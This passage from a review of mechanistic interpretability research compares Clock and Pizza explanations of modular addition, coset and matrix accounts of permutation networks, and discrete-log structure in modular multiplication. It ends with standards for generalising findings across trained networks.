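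In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the share of such waves was larger in at least one place. The attention weights of the head at k = 52 imply that, along the direction where it carries sin x and sin y, the plain average accounts for about 80% of the variance and the wave in a + b for about 13%. The neurons also receive the output of other heads, so the wave's share in their inputs was probably lower. Attention clearly multiplied in this network, but much less than the idealized Clock requires.

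Training settings could explain some of the difference between studies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs in batches of 59, with much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues and 1,024 neurons per layer (512 according to one appendix). Since wider networks are more likely to be Pizzas, the larger layer may have favored discs. The weight decay was also 25 times as strong for ordinary attention as for uniform attention, so it is hard to attribute any remaining difference to attention alone. These objections don't apply to the disc in the Clock that Zhong and colleagues released, since they trained that network themselves.

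*Assign and Add* (2026) offers some evidence from a related task, where a transformer adds numbers that may be given as named variables. The attention weights select the right inputs, and the second layer's value weights and neurons then do the modular addition. So a transformer with ordinary attention can use its attention weights to select rather than to multiply. But this task requires the network to look up variables, which plain modular addition does not.

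Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have stated the claim more and less strongly. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, calls Clock and Pizza circuits topologically equivalent. Taken literally, this can't be right, since a circle has a loop and a disc has none. It makes sense only as a statement about the networks labelled Clock and Pizza. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations* says that both kinds of transformer have Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and in the logits. This milder version fits the evidence better than the claim that the Clock does not occur.

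### What evens out Model B's logits?

If Model B's neurons receive a disc, its correct logits should depend on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the correct logits do depend on a − b in networks with ordinary attention. In the released Clock, the total activity of a cluster is highest when a = b and falls as a and b move apart, and they infer that the logits must vary in the same way. But Zhong and colleagues saw no such pattern in Model B's correct logits.

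The activity is not conclusive evidence about the logits, because the output weights can emphasize a small part of the activity that varies differently. Other circles could also compensate, and so could waves of twice the main frequency, as in the networks of Yip and colleagues. But circle isolation removes both the other circles and these waves, and Model B's accuracy still did not vary with a − b.

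Attention is the most likely explanation. The product that a head can add to its plain average vanishes when a and b are equal and can be largest when they are opposite, which is where a Pizza needs help. For a head like the one at k = 52, the product is

(cos x − cos y)·(sin x − sin y) = −(1 − cos(x − y))·sin(x + y).

The product's strength rises from 0 for equal inputs to 2 for opposite ones. The output weights can reverse its minus sign. The table shows a Pizza plus a product of this form, scaled for illustration to reach a strength of 0.8 for opposite pairs.

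| Angle between a and b on the circle | Pizza | Product from attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The total is nearly constant, so a network could have a disc in its first layer and still produce logits much like a Clock's. Such a network would still use the Pizza algorithm, with attention compensating for its weaknesses.

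However, the released Clock may contain too little of the product for this explanation to work. If the product reached the logits through the same neurons as the disc, with evenly spread phases, it would have to account for about 8% of the variance in those neurons' inputs. In the released Clock, less than 1% of the cluster's variance was outside its first two components. That much would raise the correct logit for opposite pairs to only about a quarter of its value for equal pairs. For the explanation to hold, the product would have to reach the logits another way, such as through the skip connection around the ReLU layer or through a few neurons with unusually large output weights.

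No published experiment settles the question. A simple test would be to take the trained Model B, fix its attention weights at ½, isolate each circle again and see which pairs fail. If only the nearly opposite pairs fail, Model B is a Pizza that uses attention to correct its errors on those pairs. If accuracy collapses for all pairs, the network depends on multiplication in attention much as Zhong and colleagues described, despite the disc.

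## How far can one reverse-engineered network stand for others?

Two accounts of trained networks can disagree because the networks work differently or because researchers have described the same computation in different terms. Only the first makes it risky to generalize from one network. For the Clock and the Pizza, the evidence so far points to both causes. For two related tasks, combining permutations and multiplying modulo a prime, researchers have since traced much of the disagreement to how the computations were described.

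### Two explanations for permutations

A permutation of five objects moves each object to a new position or leaves it in place. There are 120 permutations, and applying two in sequence is always equivalent to applying a single permutation. Researchers train networks to predict that permutation from the two inputs, a task much like modular addition except that the order of the inputs matters. The networks usually have separate embeddings for the two inputs and a single ReLU layer, with no attention. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses this set-up, training on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs and testing on the other 8,640.

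Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such a network represents each permutation as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices for a and b. To score a candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries, a total known as the trace:

score(c) = trace(M(a) · M(b) · M(c)⁻¹)

The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because M(c)⁻¹ then cancels the other two matrices. The Clock is a special case for modular addition, where M(a) is a rotation by the angle w_k a. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, so the trace is 2·cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's logit.

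In the network the researchers studied most closely, two kinds of matrix, one 4 × 4 and the other a single number, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 (4 × 4 + 1) of 120 possible independent directions. When they kept only the part of the logits that these matrices explained, the test loss fell by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. In their account, each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular set of permutations, such as the 24 that move object 1 to position 5. Such a set is a coset, the counterpart of a set of numbers that share a remainder. Their explanation does not involve matrix multiplication.

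The neuron for this set adds one contribution from each input:

| Position m | Contribution if the first permutation moves object 1 to m | Contribution if the second moves the object at m to position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose that the first permutation moves object 1 to position 2. If the second moves the object at position 2 to position 5, the contributions of 2 and −2 cancel. If the second instead moves the object at position 4 to position 5, the total is 4 and the neuron becomes active. The total is zero exactly when the two permutations together move object 1 to position 5, so an active neuron rules out every answer that does so. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the pairs whose total is negative. Testing all 25 combinations of object and position is enough to identify any permutation.

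Extensive evidence supported this account. Nearly all the neurons showed the coset pattern, and removing the few exceptions left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while doing so for both inputs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which makes sense if each neuron detects whether its two contributions cancel.

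Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication would appear in a network that used cosets too. For example, the logits would follow the traces because a trace is closely related to the number of cosets that two permutations share. They found no sign of the multiplication itself, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

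In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained another 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Every network they examined had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Both earlier groups had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but it remained unclear how the neurons work together.

Their unified account is easiest to picture with four objects, each matched to a corner of a tetrahedron. Each permutation of the objects is then a rotation or reflection that moves the corners the same way. A neuron starts with one corner, moves it by the input permutation (or, for one of the inputs, by its reverse), and measures how far along a fixed direction it lands.

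That measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of the rotation or reflection matrix, which is why Chughtai and colleagues saw matrices. It also depends only on where one corner lands, so all permutations that send the corner to the same place give the same value, which is why Stander and colleagues saw cosets. With five objects, the shape is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table are their positions along one direction. The complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, or 25 in all.

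This account also explains why networks learn one of the two kinds of 4 × 4 matrix for this task much more often than the other. The common kind needs a set of only five points, while the other needs at least ten and therefore 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and measures the gap between the correct answer's logit and the next highest. It then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the gap is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. If an explanation leaves out too much, the possible difference is so large that the guarantee is worthless.

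The program based on cosets couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network, although every network answered every input correctly. The program based on the unified account guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, and at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It took about a third as long as trying every input. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it doesn't explain how the ReLU layer multiplies matrices.

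Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But when they repeated the earlier interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not fit, the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have exposed a wrong account, but passing them supported the coset account less than it seemed to.

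Wu and colleagues still found specific departures from their own account in 45 of the 100 networks, so anyone who reverse-engineered just one at random would have had a 45% chance of picking an exception. In some of these exceptions, the neurons measured along different directions instead of a shared one. Those networks had higher loss and larger weights, as if training had settled on a worse solution.

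Repeating an analysis on many networks does not protect against a mistake made every time. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded that networks consistently learn one algorithm and differ only in their choice of matrices. Their finding that networks use matrices held up across networks, but their analysis did not explain the ReLU layer in any of them, so repeating it on more networks could not have revealed the gap.

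### Multiplication in a different order

Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to require a more complicated method than addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), earlier researchers found that networks trained on multiplication use every frequency, with no simple pattern. Nguyen showed that this apparent complexity came from listing the numbers in their ordinary order.

The prime 7 is small enough to show the reordering in full. The powers of 3, reduced modulo 7, run through every number from 1 to 6:

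| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 (mod 7) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. To multiply 4 by 5, add their exponents, 4 and 5, to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, and this is correct because 4 × 5 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. So multiplication modulo 7 is addition modulo 6 with the numbers renamed.

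A network can therefore place the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and add angles or average points as before. In that order, the first coordinates are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, which form a single cosine wave. Listed from 1 to 6, they are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.

An ordinary Fourier transform hides this circle by spreading it evenly across frequencies. If 0 sits at the center, the transform modulo 7 gives the circle exactly the same strength at frequencies 1, 2 and 3. A classical result about Gauss sums shows that the strengths are also equal for every other odd prime. A network that uses a single circle in logarithm order would therefore be expected to show "all frequencies" in an ordinary transform.

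Nguyen's transformer multiplied modulo 113 and had the same design as Nanda and colleagues' addition network. With the numbers in ordinary order, no frequency stood out, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its strength in one frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers, leaving the weights unchanged, four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56) and 496 neurons exceeded 85%. Networks for ten primes from 59 to 113 had between four and seven main frequencies.

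Nguyen calls the mechanism a Clock, but a Pizza in logarithm order would also have a few strong frequencies and neurons that are each tuned to one of them. The experiments give stronger evidence for the circles and their order than for how the network combines the inputs. Nguyen does not claim that this is the only possible algorithm, and reports that it formed in about 80% of random seeds for p = 113.

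The reordering works because multiplying by any number from 1 to 112 can be undone. With a composite modulus, multiplying by some nonzero numbers can't be undone. Modulo 15, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so knowing the product isn't enough to tell whether 3 was multiplied by 4 or 14. Addition can always be undone, so no renaming can turn the whole multiplication table into an addition table.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied multiplication mainly with the modulus 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. The researchers sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication can be undone, so they could reorder each class separately. In the five largest classes, a fraction of the available frequencies then accounted for over 94% of the embedding's strength. Most of these results come from one seed.

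In both studies, researchers had to know which mathematical structure to look for before they could see a simple pattern. So a dense spectrum may mean only that nobody has tried the right order yet.

### Can evidence single out one mechanism?

Better descriptions settled much of the disagreement in these cases, but several explanations of one network may pass every test that researchers apply. For example, a network that computes whether exactly one of two statements is true could produce the same answers in two ways. It could check that at least one statement is true but not both, or it could check whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse.

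Looking inside the network may not be enough to decide which explanation of it is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026), many different circuits satisfied the current criteria at the same time, as did many interpretations of those circuits and many ways of matching an algorithm's variables to the network's parts.

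Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked for the same problem in language models. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The tokens came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. For each model and condition, they ran an automated search three times. The search deletes connections that hardly affect the output and returns the rest as a circuit. This gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

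The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but this is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Connections found only for one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands did not disrupt the computation. Even repeated searches in the same band returned different circuits.

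To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same tests then detected the difference in six such networks. In the Pythia models, though, the tests could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

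This study shows that two different circuit diagrams are poor evidence of two mechanisms unless someone also tests whether the circuits can replace each other. It compared circuits within one network at a time, so it doesn't show that separately trained networks share a mechanism.

The problem is less severe for an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza, because their predictions differ. Their logits vary differently with a − b, and holding the attention weights constant would damage only the Clock. Evidence can separate two explanations whenever they predict different results for some measurement or intervention. If all their predictions are the same, it is hard to see what further fact would make one of them right. The disputes about modular addition have mostly involved explanations with different predictions, but about measurements that nobody had made.

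### Clock-like addition in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) attributes a Clock to three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. For ordinary sums of numbers up to 99, the paper found that the models represent each input on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and on a straight line, and represent a + b the same way at the final position. But a Pizza also ends with a point whose angle encodes a + b, so this result does not show how the models computed the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate that step and cite the Pizza as a reason for caution, but their main experiments do not test for it. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, the neurons that build the sum mostly receive separate waves in a and in b. That looks more like the input to a simple neuron than the output of attention that has already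 multiplied the waves. A Pizza can be tested for, because its circle of period 10 should give no signal when the last digits of a and b differ by 5.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study led by the company Goodfire, examined how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model computes 8 + 6 = 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. It also represents the months on a circle, but does not rotate around it to find the answer. Removing 28 neurons from one layer reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. On questions about months, days and hours, one sum responds to a and the other to b in about 17 of the 28 neurons. The model can therefore multiply without using attention, so the original contrast between the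 Clock and the Pizza does not carry over directly. The main experiments do not compare those two algorithms. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, the researchers call their explanation incomplete because they could change the model's answers only by enlarging the circles to many times their natural size. They also do not assume that other models use the same mechanism.

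### Which level of sameness matters?

Zhong and colleagues use the Pizza algorithm to warn that an explanation of one network may not fit a similar one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that the networks are alike when described at the right level, because each implements a version of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and their first layers usually form a disc or a torus. The weak universality of Chughtai and colleagues combines parts of both positions. Like Zhong and colleagues, they concluded that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks".

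These positions conflict less once we ask what someone wants to do with the explanation.

| Aim in a new network | What it must share with the network already studied |
|---|---|
| Choose a method of analysis, such as a Fourier transform | Circles, with the numbers in a known order |
| Estimate how many frequencies to expect | The abstract algorithm and a similar design |
| Predict how confidence varies with a − b | The way it combines a and b, including any correction |
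| Predict which inputs are weakest, or delete a circle | All of the above, plus the frequencies |

The last row is the most demanding. Two networks for p = 59 can both be Pizzas and still have different weak pairs, because a circle's frequency determines which pairs are nearly opposite on it and therefore weak. In Model A, the weak differences between a and b are 2, 10 and 26 (and 57, 49 and 33 in the other direction). The main network of Yip and colleagues uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, so its weak differences are 4, 7, 18 and 27 (and 55, 52, 41 and 32), none of which are weak in Model A.

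So even if both networks are Pizzas, researchers can't assume that a prediction about particular inputs for one will hold for the other. They would have to measure the second network's frequencies and the strength of its correction. The analysis of the first network is still valuable, because without it they wouldn't know to measure these.

Other work depends much less on identifying the exact algorithm. Riemenschneider and Frank trained transformers to do arithmetic in two artificial languages with no words in common, and asked when the same number gets similar representations in both. They describe the addition mechanism as the Clock and acknowledge in a footnote that other algorithms may emerge. To test the mechanism, they removed the main Fourier directions from 20 networks per condition, and accuracy fell by at least 96 percentage points in every network. A network using the Pizza algorithm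 would also lose accuracy, so this test can't distinguish the two. But their conclusions depend on which numbers the tasks identify uniquely, not on how the networks add them, so the Clock label could be wrong without affecting the main result.

### What a claim about many networks should report

Even when networks trained from a few random seeds all learn the same mechanism, many others may not. Nanda and colleagues got the same result in five networks that differed only in their starting weights. If a mechanism forms in 80% of runs, as Nguyen found for multiplication, five runs will all show it about a third of the time. At the 95% confidence level, five agreeing runs are compatible with exceptions in up to 45% of networks. That limit falls to 14% with 20 agreeing runs and 3% with 100. These figures assume that researchers count every successful run. When they discard some, as Zhong and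 colleagues did with non-circular embeddings, their results apply only to the kind of network they kept.

A single run can still support a detailed claim about one network. *Assign and Add* isolates the part of a transformer that does modular addition and shows that this part alone answers 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The researchers base their analysis mainly on one training run and say they expect it to hold for others. That expectation is reasonable, especially since they saw the same attention patterns in other runs, but for the rest of the mechanism it is still a prediction.

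Training one architecture from more random seeds doesn't show what a different architecture would learn. If every network in a sample has uniform attention, researchers couldn't learn from even a thousand of them what networks that can multiply in attention would do. Width, depth and weight decay can matter too, so researchers should report the range over which they varied each one and whether they varied it separately from the others.

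Researchers who claim to have explained a network should also name the rival explanation and report how it would have scored on the same test. Model A's 75% fit to the Clock formula, for example, is no evidence of a Clock, because an ideal Pizza would fit at least as well. The coset interventions had a similar weakness. If nobody has worked out what a rival predicts, a good score shows only that the test did not rule out the favored explanation.

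Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that transformers with uniform and ordinary attention "implement the same algorithm", but their best evidence supports a narrower claim about first-layer representations. Two networks could have matching first-layer representations and still differ in how their confidence varies with a − b.

A claim about the networks of Yip and colleagues that meets these standards might read as follows. In at least 78 of 151 one-layer transformers with uniform attention, trained for p = 59 from different seeds, the neurons' output phases were close to double their input phases at every main frequency. The researchers split the output of only one network into parts. In that network, the absolute-value half of ReLU fitted the Pizza formula better than the Clock formula, while the complete logits fitted the Clock formula better. This claim is much narrower than "transformers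 add with a Pizza", but it specifies which networks the finding covers, which rival explanation the researchers tested and where the choice between the two explanations remains unsettled.
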